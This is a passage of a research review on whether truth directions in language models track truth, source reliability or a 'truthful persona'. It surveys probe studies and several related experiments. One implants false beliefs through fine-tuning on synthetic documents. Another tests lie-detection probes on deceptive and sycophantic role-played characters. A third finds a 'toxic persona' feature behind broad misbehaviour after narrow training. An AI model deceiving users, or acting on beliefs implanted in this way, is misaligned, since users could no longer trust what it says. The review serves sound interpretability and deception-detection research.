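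Suppose the next claim must end in either the true word or one particular false word. After three truths, a model that still gives the true word a probability of 0.70 has an expected loss of 0.49, and moving to 0.84 cuts this to 0.44. After the falsehood, moving from 0.70 to 0.57 cuts the loss from 0.72 to 0.68. These reductions are small but recur throughout the training text. The model can achieve them only if it can distinguish the true word from the false one, because an estimate that the author is right 84% of the time doesn't determine which word should get the 84%.

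The estimate also applies to anything the author says next. If the author goes on to say that a town hall has 14 rooms, and the model knows nothing about the building, a reliability feature will have the same value as if the author had said 15. If the model does know whether the next claim is true, that claim changes the estimate, but the earlier passage still counts. The chance that the author is reliable becomes:

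| Passage so far | After a true next claim | After a false next claim |
|---|---|---|
| Three known truths | 0.91 | 0.54 |
| One known falsehood | 0.26 | 0.04 |

As with the encyclopaedia and the pamphlet, a reliability direction would rank the trusted author's falsehood (0.54) above the distrusted author's truth (0.26), and a truth direction should do the reverse. This test works only if the model has high confidence about the facts. When its confidence is low, it should assign a higher probability to a claim from a more reliable author, so a truth direction's score would also rise with the author's reliability.

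### Cues in the training text

To predict text, a model may be able to use the name of an outlet, a web domain or a style as well as claims it can check. Several experiments show that knowing the source helps prediction. *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025) found that perplexity, a measure of the average loss, fell faster in pretraining when every document began with its web address. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) reports gains from the same idea in models with 600 million to 8 billion parameters. Its method omits the addresses for the last 10% of training so that the finished model can work without them.

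These gains may have nothing to do with reliability. *Beyond URLs* (2025) notes that a domain such as en.wikipedia.org usually indicates a document's format and quality, while the rest of the address indicates its topic. Each part helped on its own, but less than the full address. *Metadata Conditioning* also tested hashed addresses, which replace each address with a meaningless code, and concluded that addresses mainly serve to group documents from the same source. For example, a recipe site's address can help a model predict a list of ingredients even if the model does not represent whether the site is accurate.

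Most pretraining documents have no source label. *The SMeL Test* (2025), a benchmark of media literacy in language models, argues that models must therefore tell sources apart mainly by superficial features of style.

### Learning which sources to trust

*Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov et al., 2024; first circulated in 2023) tested whether a model can learn to trust one source more than another when only meaningless tags identify the sources. The researchers wrote six questions about each of 4,000 famous people and replaced the names with random aliases. Separate documents defined the aliases with text such as "qwerty xyz Cleopatra", where "xyz" is the alias and "qwerty" is the tag for the source.

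Krasheninnikov and colleagues fine-tuned Pythia, a 2.8-billion-parameter model, in two stages. The first stage used questions and answers together with definitions that matched aliases to people. Each definition had one of two tags, one always used for definitions that agreed with the answers and the other for definitions that disagreed. For example, if a definition with the first tag identified "xyz" as Cleopatra, the answers described xyz as a queen. The second stage used only definitions, with new aliases and new people. The researchers then asked the model questions about the new aliases.

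The model answered more of these questions correctly when the definition had the reliable tag. Nothing in the second stage rewarded this, because it contained no questions and the training loss was essentially the same for both kinds of definition. The first stage had changed how the model learned from later text, which is why Krasheninnikov and colleagues call the effect implicit meta-learning. They describe the difference over 20 repetitions as small but significant. It was larger when they asked directly for the name behind an alias.

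They also varied how often each tag's definitions were correct. When both tags were right half the time, the model did not distinguish between them. When the trusted tag was right 95% of the time and the distrusted one 5%, the tag mattered more than the evidence, and the model absorbed the trusted tag's wrong definitions more than the distrusted tag's correct ones. Among Pythia models of different sizes, the effect first became noticeable at one billion parameters.

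One result is hard to explain if the model had learned to trust the reliable tag. In the second stage, some definitions carried a third tag that the model had never seen. If the model had learned to trust one tag and distrust the other, its results for the unfamiliar tag should have fallen between those for the other two. But on the direct question about names, it did better with the unfamiliar tag than with the reliable one. Krasheninnikov and colleagues have no explanation for this, though the model did better with the reliable tag when they combined the two stages into one.

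Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023), in *Taken out of context*, used invented news outlets instead of random strings. They fine-tuned GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, on conflicting descriptions of fictitious chatbots from "TechNews" and "BusinessNews". For 40 of the 60 chatbots, the model also saw descriptions with no source, which agreed with TechNews at a set rate. They tested it on the other 20:

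| Reliability of TechNews | Model gives the TechNews version |
|---|---|
| 100% | 98% |
| 90% | 100% |
| 75% | 92% |
| 50% | 60% |

The preference is strong, but the test only required the model to recall a description. Early attempts to make the model act on the more reliable source's description were inconclusive.

*Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) interprets findings like these as the model inferring that a source is reliable, because this would explain why other training documents agree with it, and then applying that hypothesis to the source's new claims. The reasoning is much the same as in the example with reliable and careless authors. But "reliable" in these experiments means agreeing with the rest of the training text. Krasheninnikov and colleagues warn that a model could therefore also treat widespread conspiracy theories and common misunderstandings as reliable.

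They offer two possible mechanisms. One concerns gradients, the changes that training on a document would make to the model's weights. If a definition's gradient points in nearly the same direction as the gradient of a correct answer about the alias, learning the definition also improves the answer. After the first stage, the gradients of new definitions and their answers were better aligned when the definitions had the reliable tag than when they had the unreliable tag, even though the model had not yet trained on any of these definitions. In theory, training on small batches encourages such alignment. The effect weakened with larger batches, but overall performance also fell, so this evidence is ambiguous.

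The other mechanism is selective retrieval. The model might store the two sources' definitions in slightly different places and learn to retrieve only the reliable source's. To test this, Krasheninnikov and colleagues used a linear probe to predict which tag had marked an alias's definition from the activations on a question about that alias. The probe failed when the definitions followed the standard order of tag, alias and name. The researchers also suggest that the tags may come to mean something like "is" and "is not", but they regard this as an interpretation, not an explanation, because nothing in the training required the model to apply that meaning to new definitions.

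The failed probe matters because a truth direction could depend on which sources the model trusted during training without encoding the reliability of the author it is currently reading. This could happen if trust works through the gradients, where it would affect which claims the model learns without requiring it to record where each came from.

### Whether a stated source moves the truth direction

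Stated sources affect what models answer. Kumar and Chopra (2026), in *Authority Bias in Language Models*, added a note attributing a specific wrong answer to "the verified source". In seven of eight models, the note overturned between 45% and 88% of the answers that had been correct without it. More authoritative wording generally had more effect. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (2026) found that models' preferences for particular real publishers largely determined which news stories they selected, more than the content did.

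Kumar and Chopra also found directions in the activations that control this deference. In Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B, removing a "source" direction cut agreement with the incorrect source by 70 percentage points, while removing a direction fitted to a user's claim of expertise cut it by only 11 points. When the wrong answer came from the user, removing the user direction had the larger effect. So the model distinguishes between sources and users, and the distinction affects its answers. But they measured the model's answers, not the scores of a truth probe, so an authoritative note could either move the claim along the truth direction or leave the model repeating a claim it still represents as false.

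Models also store the reputations of real outlets. In *Brand-as-Memory*, Liao and Cao (2026) gave vision-language models screenshots of news articles and changed only the outlet's name at the top. In a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the log-odds of a "yes" to a question about credibility ranged from 6.3 for the *New York Times* to −4.6 for the *National Enquirer*. The order largely matched professional ratings (rank correlation 0.88), although eight outlets are too few to estimate the correlation precisely. Across seven models, the outlet's name or domain could override the evidence in the article, but a named author, an authority cited in the text or the page layout did not.

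However, Liao and Cao asked whether this was "a credible, trustworthy news source", so a model that judges by the publisher is answering the question as worded. The result shows that a model can estimate an outlet's reliability from its name, but it gives little evidence about whether that estimate affects how the model represents an individual claim.

Truth probes respond to the surrounding text. In *Truth-value judgment in language models*, Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024) placed premises before a statement and measured how the probe's score for it changed. Supporting premises raised the score and contradicting ones lowered it, as they should if the probe tracks truth. But with probes trained on statements without premises, an unrelated sentence or a string of random characters often moved the score about as much as a relevant premise did. This result doesn't show whether the probes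 track source reliability. If they do, random characters, which suggest an unreliable source, should move the scores of all the statements after them in the same direction, but the study's measure for irrelevant text records only the size of the change.

Schouten and colleagues also labelled the same premises "incorrect" to see whether the model would follow the label or its own knowledge. In the later layers of OLMo-7B, the probe's scores depended more on the label in the instruction-tuned version than in the original. They suggest that instruction tuning makes a model more likely to represent earlier assertions as true, even when it would otherwise represent them as false. If so, a source might influence the truth direction more in a chatbot than in the text predictor it was built from.

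Persuasive text alone doesn't seem to be enough to make a model represent a falsehood as it represents truths. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder et al., 2025) tested Llama 3.3 70B with the most effective of 20 prompts written to convince it of a falsehood, such as that cakes normally bake at 450 °F. The model often acted on the claim, but its activations remained distinct from those for genuine knowledge. Fine-tuning on 40,000 synthetic documents that assumed the claim was true made most implanted claims resemble genuine knowledge in the model's activations, except for those that contradicted basic facts about the world. The failure of prompting is only weak evidence against the view that truth directions encode source reliability, because a false claim in a prompt is itself a sign that its author is unreliable.

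Training can make a tag in the prompt change how a model internally processes a false statement. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on documents about thousands of false facts, each preceded by a tag stating the fact. They then put new false facts in the tag and counted how often words such as "false" and "wrong" appeared when they decoded the model's middle layers. In the original model, these words appeared much more often for false facts than when the prompt contained no fact. In the fine-tuned model, false facts in the tag looked like true ones by this measure. False facts stated in the prompt without the tag had a smaller effect.

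The tag wasn't presented as a source, but it behaved like one that is never wrong, because every synthetic document agreed with the fact in its tag. Of these experiments, this one comes closest to showing that a trusted label can change an internal signal of truth. But a truth feature would also change if the model had come to accept the tagged fact. To show that the signal encodes reliability, Sutradhar and Roger would have had to find that the tag also raised the signal for other claims from the same source, including ones the model could recognise as false.

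None of these studies attributes well-known truths and falsehoods to both trusted and distrusted sources and then applies a truth probe at the end of each claim, so we lack direct evidence of how much a truth direction reflects source reliability. The experiment would be fairly simple to run, for example with Reuters and the *National Enquirer* as the sources. It would have to include a check that the probe still works inside a passage, because *How Context Shapes Truth* (2026) found that adding context changes both the direction and the length of the vector separating true from false statements, by amounts that depend on the layer. Otherwise, a probe fitted to statements without context could give different scores just because the direction had changed.

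### The bootstrapping objection

The example with three true claims assumed that the model had learned in training that they were true. To raise its estimate of the author's reliability from 0.50 to 0.85, the model has to compare each claim with what it learned. It must therefore record whether the claim matched before it can update the estimate. That record is something like a truth feature, and a truth probe might be reading it directly. On this objection, inferring reliability from content cannot replace a truth-like comparison, because it depends on one.

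A defender of the source reading can reply that a model could infer a source's reliability from names and style alone. It could learn from other pages that the *National Enquirer* is unreliable, without checking any of its stories. It could also learn to trust a source the way Krasheninnikov and colleagues' model learned to trust the reliable tag. That model did so because the definitions with the tag helped predict other documents. Weight updates could build up this trust over many documents, so the model wouldn't have to compare a claim with anything while reading it.

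Names and style cannot explain why probes easily separate true from false bare statements, which have no named source and share one style. The wording of these statements is also a poor guide to their truth, since the word-based classifiers in *How High Is 0.6?* did little better than guessing on most of the standard truth datasets. Names and style could still shift a statement's position along the truth direction in longer passages, which give the model more information about the source.

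But the objection does not show that the model has a feature for truth, because the model compares a claim with its memory and not with the world. As *The SMeL Test* notes, models do not cleanly attribute what they have stored to sources, so the memory used to check a claim may come from an unreliable source. If most of the training text repeats an error, the error will match the model's memory, and authors who repeat it will look reliable. Ravfogel and colleagues' small transformer learns this kind of comparison, in which frequent pairings stand in for truth. The claims a real model stores may depend on which authors it has learned to group together, as the truthful persona hypothesis proposes.

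## The truthful persona learned from pretraining text

The truthful persona that Joshi and colleagues propose would let a model apply what it has learned to new authors and subjects. A model that recognised the persona in a passage about vaccines could use it to predict what the same author will write about earthquakes. A model that judged every source separately would have to start again with each new author, and with each new subject a familiar author wrote about.

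### Personas, agents and text

Joshi and colleagues picture pretraining text as the output of a chain:

persona λ → agent θ → text x.

Here θ stands for the agent's beliefs and style. In the paper's example, the BBC and the *New York Times* are agents with a truthful persona, while InfoWars and the site Before It's News have an untruthful one.

The model sees only the text. To predict how a passage continues, an ideal predictor would work back to the persona and then forward again:

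p(next text | text so far) = Σ p(persona | text so far) × p(next text | persona, text so far),

where the sum runs over the personas.

This helps only if authors who are right about one subject tend to be right about others. Suppose that half of all authors are right about vaccines and half are right about earthquakes. An author who is right about vaccines has a 50% chance of being right about earthquakes if the two are unrelated, but a higher chance, say 90%, if they are strongly correlated. Joshi and colleagues assume that no single source is right about everything, so a model can form a general notion of truth only by connecting sources that are right about different things.

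Their hypothesis makes two claims:

1. Language models infer from the context whether the text comes from a truthful or untruthful group of agents, represent that persona in their activations, and generate text to match.
2. They can do this only if the truthful agents in the pretraining data really share a persona, meaning that their texts have features in common.

Joshi and colleagues deliberately leave open what the common features are, which might be a formal style or agreement on certain facts. They restrict the hypothesis to falsehoods in the training text, such as conspiracy theories, and exclude hallucinations.

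### Predicting a false answer from the question

Joshi and colleagues looked for a persona in a real model, Alpaca, a version of Meta's LLaMA that a Stanford team had trained to follow instructions. Alpaca answered each question in *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2022), a benchmark of 817 questions that some people answer falsely because of a misconception. An OpenAI model fine-tuned on the benchmark's own data then labelled each answer truthful or untruthful.

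The researchers then trained linear probes to predict the label from Alpaca's activations on the question, before it began to answer. They trained on half of the questions and tested on the other half, over 20 random splits. The best probe, at layer 17, reached a weighted F1 score of about 65%. The F1 score for each class is 2PR / (P + R), where P is the share of the probe's predictions of that class that are right and R is the share of the class that it finds. The weighted score averages the two F1 scores in proportion to class size.

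Whether 65% is a good score depends on how often Alpaca answers truthfully. The judge rated 39% of its answers truthful on a test set of 164 questions. At that rate, a probe that always predicted "untruthful" would have a weighted F1 of about 46% and would be right 61% of the time. Joshi and colleagues report a best accuracy of about 70%. The question therefore carries a modest amount of information about the coming answer.

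The probe performed at chance on the instruction that preceded every question, improved as the question went on, and did best at the question's last token. Differences between topics don't fully explain this, because the probe beat guessing within five of the six largest categories. It did much better on economics than on stereotypes, and Joshi and colleagues suggest there may be many smaller clusters of truthful agents instead of one covering every topic.

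Because the model has not answered yet, they think the probe probably detects the question's style or a false presupposition in it. For example, "Why is the COVID vaccine so deadly?" falsely presupposes that the vaccine is deadly, and people tend to ask it where the replies are also false. A model that has learned this pattern can infer an untruthful persona from the question.

But the probe might also be detecting that Alpaca doesn't know the answer. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* cites work by Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues (2025) showing that, before models generate an answer, they represent whether it will be correct. A model could do this by estimating how hard the question is, without representing any kind of author. An experimenter could tell the two explanations apart by asking about the same fact and changing only how the question is asked. The probe's prediction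 should then change only if the probe is detecting a persona.

### Fine-tuning on truthful answers

If Alpaca has a truthful persona, training it to answer some questions truthfully should make it more truthful about everything else. Joshi and colleagues fine-tuned it on truthful answers to 80% of the TruthfulQA questions and tested it on the remaining 20%. The facts in one set don't help with the other. For example, learning that blood type has no influence on personality doesn't help a model work out that one day's weather is weak evidence about the climate. They also fine-tuned Alpaca on untruthful answers, and tested both versions on 83 misconception questions adapted from BIG-bench, another benchmark.

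The percentages of truthful answers were as follows:

| Fine-tuning data | TruthfulQA, automatic judge | TruthfulQA, human judges | BIG-bench misconceptions, human judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39% | 32% | 54% |
| Truthful answers | 74% | 58% | 59% |
| Untruthful answers | 10% | 7% | 31% |
| TriviaQA | 24% | 15% | 45% |
| MS MARCO | 38% | 21% | 49% |

As controls, Joshi and colleagues fine-tuned Alpaca on ordinary questions with correct answers from TriviaQA and MS MARCO, using as many questions as in the truthful fine-tuning. Few of these questions have a popular wrong answer, so they give the model practice in answering without indicating which persona to adopt. Neither control made Alpaca more truthful, so practice in answering questions can't explain the rise in truthfulness from 39% to 74%.

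Truthfulness also improved on whole categories of questions that the researchers had left out of the fine-tuning, such as misconceptions or specialised subjects like law and nutrition. A quarter of the fine-tuning questions worked as well as all of them, and even 20 examples in the prompt substantially increased truthfulness, though 10 did not. We would expect this if fine-tuning selects a persona that the model already has, because a few hundred answers could hardly teach it the facts.

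However, Alpaca could have learned from a few hundred answers to contradict the question. Joshi and colleagues note that many TruthfulQA questions contain false presuppositions, so "no" is often the right answer. *Judging by the Cover* reports that a quarter of the benchmark's true answers open with a negation, compared with 6% of the false ones, and that true answers also tend to be longer and more hedged. If true and false answers were equally common, an answer that opened with a negation would be true about 81% of the time. The controls don't test for this shortcut, because trivia questions rarely need to be contradicted.

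A weakness in the multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA matters less for the Alpaca result, because Alpaca wrote its own answers and had no options to compare. TurnTrout (2025), in *Gaming TruthfulQA*, showed that a simple decision tree could reach 79.6% on the multiple-choice version with the question hidden. *New improved multiple choice TruthfulQA* explains that test-takers can do well by picking the odd one out, because several of the wrong options may paraphrase one another.

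The BIG-bench questions were meant to check for such shortcuts. Truthful fine-tuning raised the score there by only five percentage points, well within the margin of error of about ten points on each figure. Untruthful fine-tuning lowered it by 23 points, which is unlikely to be chance. These results are fairly good evidence that untruthfulness spreads beyond TruthfulQA, but only weak evidence that truthfulness does. The spread of untruthfulness also has a simple explanation, since a model that had learned to go along with the premise of a question would endorse misconceptions on any benchmark.

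### Agents that do arithmetic

No one can easily remove the truthful authors from the internet to see whether a model still learns about truth. Joshi and colleagues therefore built an artificial world in which they controlled every author. They trained small transformers, with four layers, from scratch on equations of the form

agent | x op y = z.

Each operator has a true reading and a false one. If the true reading of "op" is addition and the false one is subtraction, then 3 op 2 is 5 under the true reading and 1 under the false one. A truthful agent uses the true reading with probability between 0.8 and 1, and an untruthful agent with probability between 0 and 0.2.

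One experiment used four agents and between 8 and 20 operators. In the data with a truthful persona, agents A and B were truthful about every operator, and C and D about none. In the data without one, each agent was truthful about a different set of operators. The researchers trained a probe at the equals sign on half of the operators to predict whether the model's answer would be truthful, then tested it on the other half. The probe did better when the data had a truthful persona.

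This result follows almost directly from the design. The test used new operators but the same four agents, whose names appear at the start of each equation. With a truthful persona in the data, a probe that only recognised A and B would predict the model's behaviour on every operator, even if the model had not grouped A and B together. Without a truthful persona, an agent's name doesn't predict how the agent will use an operator outside the probe's training set.

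The other experiment is more informative because it requires the model to generalise from one agent to another. Agents A, B and C used all four operators in training, while D, E, F and G used only three. In the table, T means an agent mostly used the true reading, and F means it mostly used the false one.

| Operator | A, B, C with a truthful persona | A, B, C without one | D, E, F, G in both versions |
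|---|---|---|---|
| op1 | T, T, F | T, F, F | F, F, F, T |
| op2 | T, T, F | T, F, T | F, F, T, T |
| op3 | T, T, F | F, T, F | F, T, T, T |
| op4 | T, T, F | F, T, T | Not in the training data |

In the test, the model completes equations in which D, E, F or G uses op4. When the data contained a truthful persona, the model gave the true answer a high probability for G, which had been truthful about everything else, and a low probability for D, which had been untruthful about everything else. Results for E and F varied more between runs.

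Without a truthful persona there was no clear pattern, and the model assigned the false reading of op4 to G, the most truthful agent. Joshi and colleagues explain that G most resembles A, which is also truthful about op1 and op2 but uses the false reading of op4. By the same reasoning, D, which is never truthful, should get the true reading of op4 because it most resembles B and C. The model had seen at least one agent use the true reading of each operator, but nothing connected these readings with one another.

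The experiment shows that a transformer can sort agents into groups and predict an agent's behaviour from its group. It is weaker evidence about truth, because Joshi and colleagues chose at random which reading of each operator to call true. If they had swapped the labels after training, the same model would count as having learned an "untruthful persona". In real text, true beliefs have an advantage because they are consistent with one another and with events that many writers report independently, whereas people can be wrong in many different ways. Joshi and colleagues made the true and false readings equally hard to compute, and they leave open whether true answers are simpler for a model to learn in practice.

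Two more simplifications favour the hypothesis. A special token identifies the agent, while a real model must infer from the text who is writing. The truthful agents also agree about nearly every operator, whereas careful real authors often disagree.

### Both answers at once

When the small model completes an equation for an untruthful agent, it might compute only the false answer, or it might compute both answers and choose the one that suits the agent. Joshi and colleagues tested this in the model that had learned a truthful persona. They used one probe to predict the true answer to an op4 equation and another to predict the false answer. Each probe's target was the first digit where the two answers differ, and its input was the last layer's activations before the model produced that digit. For the answers 23 and 26, the targets were 3 and 6. They also used control probes to predict the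 answer that an unrelated operator would give.

| Probe's target | D | E | F | G |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True answer | 93% | 92% | 98% | 100% |
| Control for the true answer | 48% | 45% | 45% | 46% |
| False answer | 96% | 95% | 91% | 79% |
| Control for the false answer | 25% | 25% | 25% | 24% |

A probe could recover both answers whichever agent the equation named. Even for agent D, whose equations the model completes with the false answer, the probe could recover the true one 93% of the time. Joshi and colleagues infer that the model computes both answers and picks one according to the persona. This could also explain why fine-tuning makes models more truthful so quickly, since training would only have to change which answer the model picks rather than teach it new answers.

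The researchers did not test whether changing either stored answer changes the output, so the claim that the network picks between them is an interpretation. They also leave larger models to future work. A network with two readings for each of four operators can easily compute both, but a large model asked about vaccines would have to choose from many false answers.

If large models do something similar, the finding matters for truth directions because a model can represent the answer a truthful author would give even while writing as someone else. The persona would then determine the model's output without erasing that answer.

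### From a persona to a truth direction

A truth direction scores a statement that is already in the text, whereas the probe on Alpaca's questions predicts how Alpaca will answer. Suppose someone asks why the COVID vaccine is so deadly, and the next line reads "COVID vaccines are safe for most people". A truth direction should give this reply a high score. The question probe makes its prediction before the reply is written, so the prediction is the same whether the reply is true or false.

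The probe therefore measures something like source reliability, where the source is whoever is about to answer. On the persona reading, a truth direction has to track p(s | truthful persona) instead, and evidence that a direction tracks source reliability is not automatically evidence that it tracks this probability. The arithmetic experiments have the same limitation, because their probes predicted whether the model's own next answer would be truthful. Joshi and colleagues conclude that true and false statements "can be distinguished only if agents can be clustered", but they did not test their probes on finished equations.

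The finding about both answers suggests how the gap could be bridged. A model that has computed the answer a truthful author would give can compare it with the answer in the text. The result would be high for true statements and low for false ones, so it would look just like a truth direction. But this comparison is the same check against memory as in the bootstrapping objection. Calling the stored answer "what a truthful author would say" adds a testable claim only if the model uses information about authors to store it.

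The fine-tuning results could also be explained by a truth feature that does not depend on personas. If Alpaca already had such a feature, training on truthful answers could teach it to output whatever the feature marks as true, and training on untruthful answers could teach it to output what the feature marks as false. Either kind of training would generalise to unrelated questions and need few examples. The TruthfulQA results therefore fit equally well with a model that recognises truth through a persona and one that builds a truthful persona from an existing truth feature.

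Joshi and colleagues say their experiments show only that there are features a model can use to cluster truthful agents. They do not know what those features are or whether they are spurious, so they consider it hard to conclude that models have robustly learned what truthfulness is. They also say their definition of a persona is broad enough to include other mechanisms. For example, a model might learn from the labels on fact-checking websites and use them to group true and false statements. This breadth makes the hypothesis difficult to refute, because almost any regularity that distinguishes truthful text could count as a persona.

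The persona hypothesis is most open to refutation in its claim that truthful agents must share recognisable features. Ravfogel and colleagues trained a small transformer on text with no differences in style, and it still learned to separate true statements from false ones. The hypothesis could survive this result if agreement with the facts counts as a shared feature, as Joshi and colleagues allow. The model would then have to recognise agreement with the facts before it could recognise the persona, so the persona would not explain how it recognises that agreement.

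### The persona selection model

Joshi and colleagues discussed the writers of pretraining text. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), whose first author also co-wrote *The Geometry of Truth*, applies the same idea to AI assistants such as Anthropic's Claude. It compares a language model to a novelist. Pretraining teaches the model to write many characters, including real people, fictional heroes and robots, and post-training refines one of them, the Assistant. A user who talks to Claude is mainly talking to this character.

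The formal statement in *The persona selection model* has four parts. Pretraining gives the model a distribution over personas. Post-training updates this distribution, treating each training example as evidence about what the Assistant is like. The result is still a distribution, so the context can shift which version of the Assistant appears. Finally, the traits of the Assistant largely determine how the system behaves. The update amounts to Bayes' rule:

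p(persona | training examples) ∝ p(persona) × Π p(response | prompt, persona),

where the product runs over the training examples. If a careful, well-informed character is more likely than a gullible one to deny that blood type affects personality, then training on that denial makes the Assistant more like the careful character, who would also be right about the weather. This is Joshi and colleagues' explanation of their fine-tuning results in a more general form.

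Marks and colleagues draw on several experiments in which training a model on a narrow task changed its behavior more widely. In the one most relevant to truth, Betley and colleagues (2025) trained a model to use archaic names for birds. It then answered other questions as if it were living in the 19th century, for instance by claiming that the United States has 38 states. The bird names don't imply a number of states, but a writer who used them might well have believed that there were 38. So a change of persona can change what a model asserts as fact.

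Models' internal representations also provide evidence for the theory. Wang and colleagues (2025) found a "toxic persona" feature in GPT-4o that strongly controlled whether narrow training led to wider misbehaviour, and which was also active on quotations from morally questionable characters in pretraining documents. Lu and colleagues found a direction that measures how strongly a model is acting as the Assistant. It already existed before post-training, when it seemed to represent helpful, professional people. Marks and colleagues warn that features which survive from pretraining may be easier to interpret than new ones, in which case this kind of evidence would overstate the support for the theory.

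None of these experiments shows that a truth direction encodes a persona, and the theory relies on a distinction that counts against this reading. Marks and colleagues imagine a character in a story who says that water boils at 50 °C. The author may know better and want the character to be wrong, or may share the mistake. On this view, a language model has its own knowledge, as an author does, as well as representations of what its characters believe. A truth direction could reflect either. A direction that reflects the model's own knowledge should still mark the character's claim as false, while one that reflects the character's beliefs should mark it as true whenever the character sincerely believes it.

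Role-play experiments can test this, but their results differ. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* studies characters with historical worldviews. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) found that many of eight existing lie-detection probes failed when a model played a character whose beliefs contradict reality.

After post-training, the Assistant's beliefs may affect the results of a probe even on unattributed statements. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a message from a user who was about to flip a coin. The model would work out a dice probability if the coin landed heads and help poison a city's water supply if it landed tails. When the model continued the user's message, it gave "heads" a probability of 88% and "tails" 1%. Over many versions of this test, the same model before post-training usually gave the two outcomes about equal probabilities. The Assistant's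 preferences had affected text that the Assistant was not supposed to be writing, so its beliefs might also affect how the model represents an unattributed sentence. Those beliefs can't be the origin of truth directions, though, because researchers also find these directions in models without post-training.

Marks and colleagues don't claim that the theory is complete. They say that the Assistant need not be a single consistent character, and that the model doesn't always stay in character and sometimes plays the character badly. When an assistant makes a mistake no human would make, such as saying that 9.11 is larger than 9.9, they attribute it to the limits of the underlying model. This is reasonable, but it means that a factual error is rarely evidence against the theory.

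### Probes in persona coordinates

If models represent honest and dishonest characters as types, a lie detector might work better using only the part of activation space that distinguishes those types. Mahadik and Skapars tested this in *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* (May 2026), mainly on Llama 3.2-3B. They cite Joshi and colleagues and the persona selection model as inspiration.

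Mahadik and Skapars prompted the model to play eight deceptive characters, including a spin doctor and a "plausible denier", and seven honest ones, including a whistleblower and a fact-checker. Each character answered ten questions under two versions of its instructions. They averaged the layer 14 activations over all of a character's answers to get one vector per character. They then subtracted the mean of these vectors from each one and applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. They repeated the procedure with five flattering and five blunt characters to study sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear.

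The direction of greatest variation, u₁, cleanly separated the honest characters from the deceptive ones, although the analysis used no labels. The model's default assistant was close to the honest group. The separation isn't surprising, since the researchers had chosen characters that differed as much as possible in honesty. The more demanding test used ten existing datasets, five of deception and five of sycophancy, that hadn't been used to find the directions. On these datasets, u₁ alone distinguished harmful from harmless responses better than chance.

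They then trained ordinary probes on these datasets in two ways. One probe saw the full activation z, with its thousands of entries. The other saw only three numbers, the projections of z onto the three leading directions:

(z · u₁, z · u₂, z · u₃).

A linear probe on these numbers still corresponds to a single direction in activation space, but that direction must be a combination of u₁, u₂ and u₃. For most pairs of datasets, the restricted probe transferred better than the ordinary probe, with the largest gains where the ordinary probe had transferred poorly. When trained and tested on the same dataset, the restricted probe was sometimes worse, presumably because it could no longer use patterns specific to that dataset. Combining the deceptive and sycophantic characters also helped probes transfer between the two kinds of behaviour.

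Some of this improvement could come from having fewer inputs. The training sets held between 84 and 599 examples, and a probe with thousands of weights can easily overfit so few. To address this, Mahadik and Skapars included comparisons with random directions and with the leading directions of the datasets themselves, though their main claim concerns only the comparison with full activations. Several test sets had 40 examples or fewer, so individual scores are uncertain. The sycophancy datasets also fell into two groups that transferred poorly to each other, and the researchers don't know whether this reflects two kinds of persona in the model or how they built the directions.

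The study supports the idea that models represent types of speaker and that these types help to predict dishonest behaviour. It gives weaker support to the view that truth directions encode a truthful persona, because its deceptive characters mislead mostly by omission. One question concerns a summary that is technically accurate but leaves out damaging facts, and another concerns a record that is literally true but misleading without its context. A spin doctor can answer both without writing a false sentence. A direction that represents the kind of speaker should group such a summary with lies, whereas one that represents the truth of each sentence should group it with truths.

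## Truth as a hidden variable that improves prediction

Whistleblowers and spin doctors differ in style as well as honesty, so it is hard to tell whether a model has learned about truth or about speakers. Ravfogel and colleagues trained small transformers on artificial text with no differences in style between speakers, and the models still developed a truth direction.

Their explanation is truth co-occurrence, the hypothesis that true statements tend to appear near other true statements in text, and false ones near other false ones. If a passage claims that the moon landing was a hoax, a model that represents this claim as false can assign a higher probability to the passage later saying that the Earth is flat. Like Joshi and colleagues' persona hypothesis, this one assumes that some authors are more truthful than others, but it doesn't require truthful authors to share a style.

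### Four tokens and a hidden bit

Each training sequence has four tokens, x y x′ y′. The tokens x and x′ are subjects, such as "the capital of France", and y and y′ are attributes, such as "Paris". Every subject x has one correct attribute, g(x).

For each sequence, the program that generates the text draws a hidden bit T, which is 1 with probability ρ. If T is 1, both attributes are correct, as in "France Paris Japan Tokyo". If T is 0, the program picks both attributes at random, which might give "France Lima Japan Cairo". It always picks the subjects at random, so they carry no information about T. The text also has no author's name, style or topic, so the only clue to whether the second attribute, y′, will be correct is whether the first, y, is correct.

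This clue is very reliable when there are many attributes, because a random attribute is then rarely the correct one. But the model can use it only if it has memorised x's correct attribute and can compare it with y.

### What the hidden bit is worth

To see how much a model gains from knowing T, suppose that it has memorised every correct attribute but ignores T. Let |A| be the number of attributes, and assume it is large enough to neglect the chance that a random attribute is correct. The model's best strategy is to give the correct attribute for x′ a probability of ρ and to spread the remaining 1 − ρ evenly over all the others. Its average loss on y′ is then

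L(without T) = −ρ log ρ − (1 − ρ) log((1 − ρ) / |A|)
= −ρ log ρ − (1 − ρ) log(1 − ρ) + (1 − ρ) log |A|.

A model that knows T has no loss on true sequences, because it can predict y′ with certainty. On false sequences every attribute is equally likely, so its loss is log |A|. On average,

L(with T) = (1 − ρ) log |A|.

The difference between the two is

H₂(ρ) = −ρ log ρ − (1 − ρ) log(1 − ρ),

which is the binary entropy of ρ. With logarithms to base 2, it measures in bits how much we learn from seeing the result of a coin toss that lands heads with probability ρ.

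| ρ | Saving on y′, in bits | Share of the saving that comes from false sequences |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 50% |
| 0.8 | 0.72 | 64% |
| 0.99 | 0.08 | 82% |
| 1 | 0 | None |

When nearly all the text is true, using T improves prediction only slightly, and most of the improvement comes from the rare false sequences. On those, a model that doesn't use T assigns 99% probability to an answer that is almost certainly wrong. The improvement per token would be even smaller in natural text, where many tokens don't state a fact.

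### How one layer detects a mismatch

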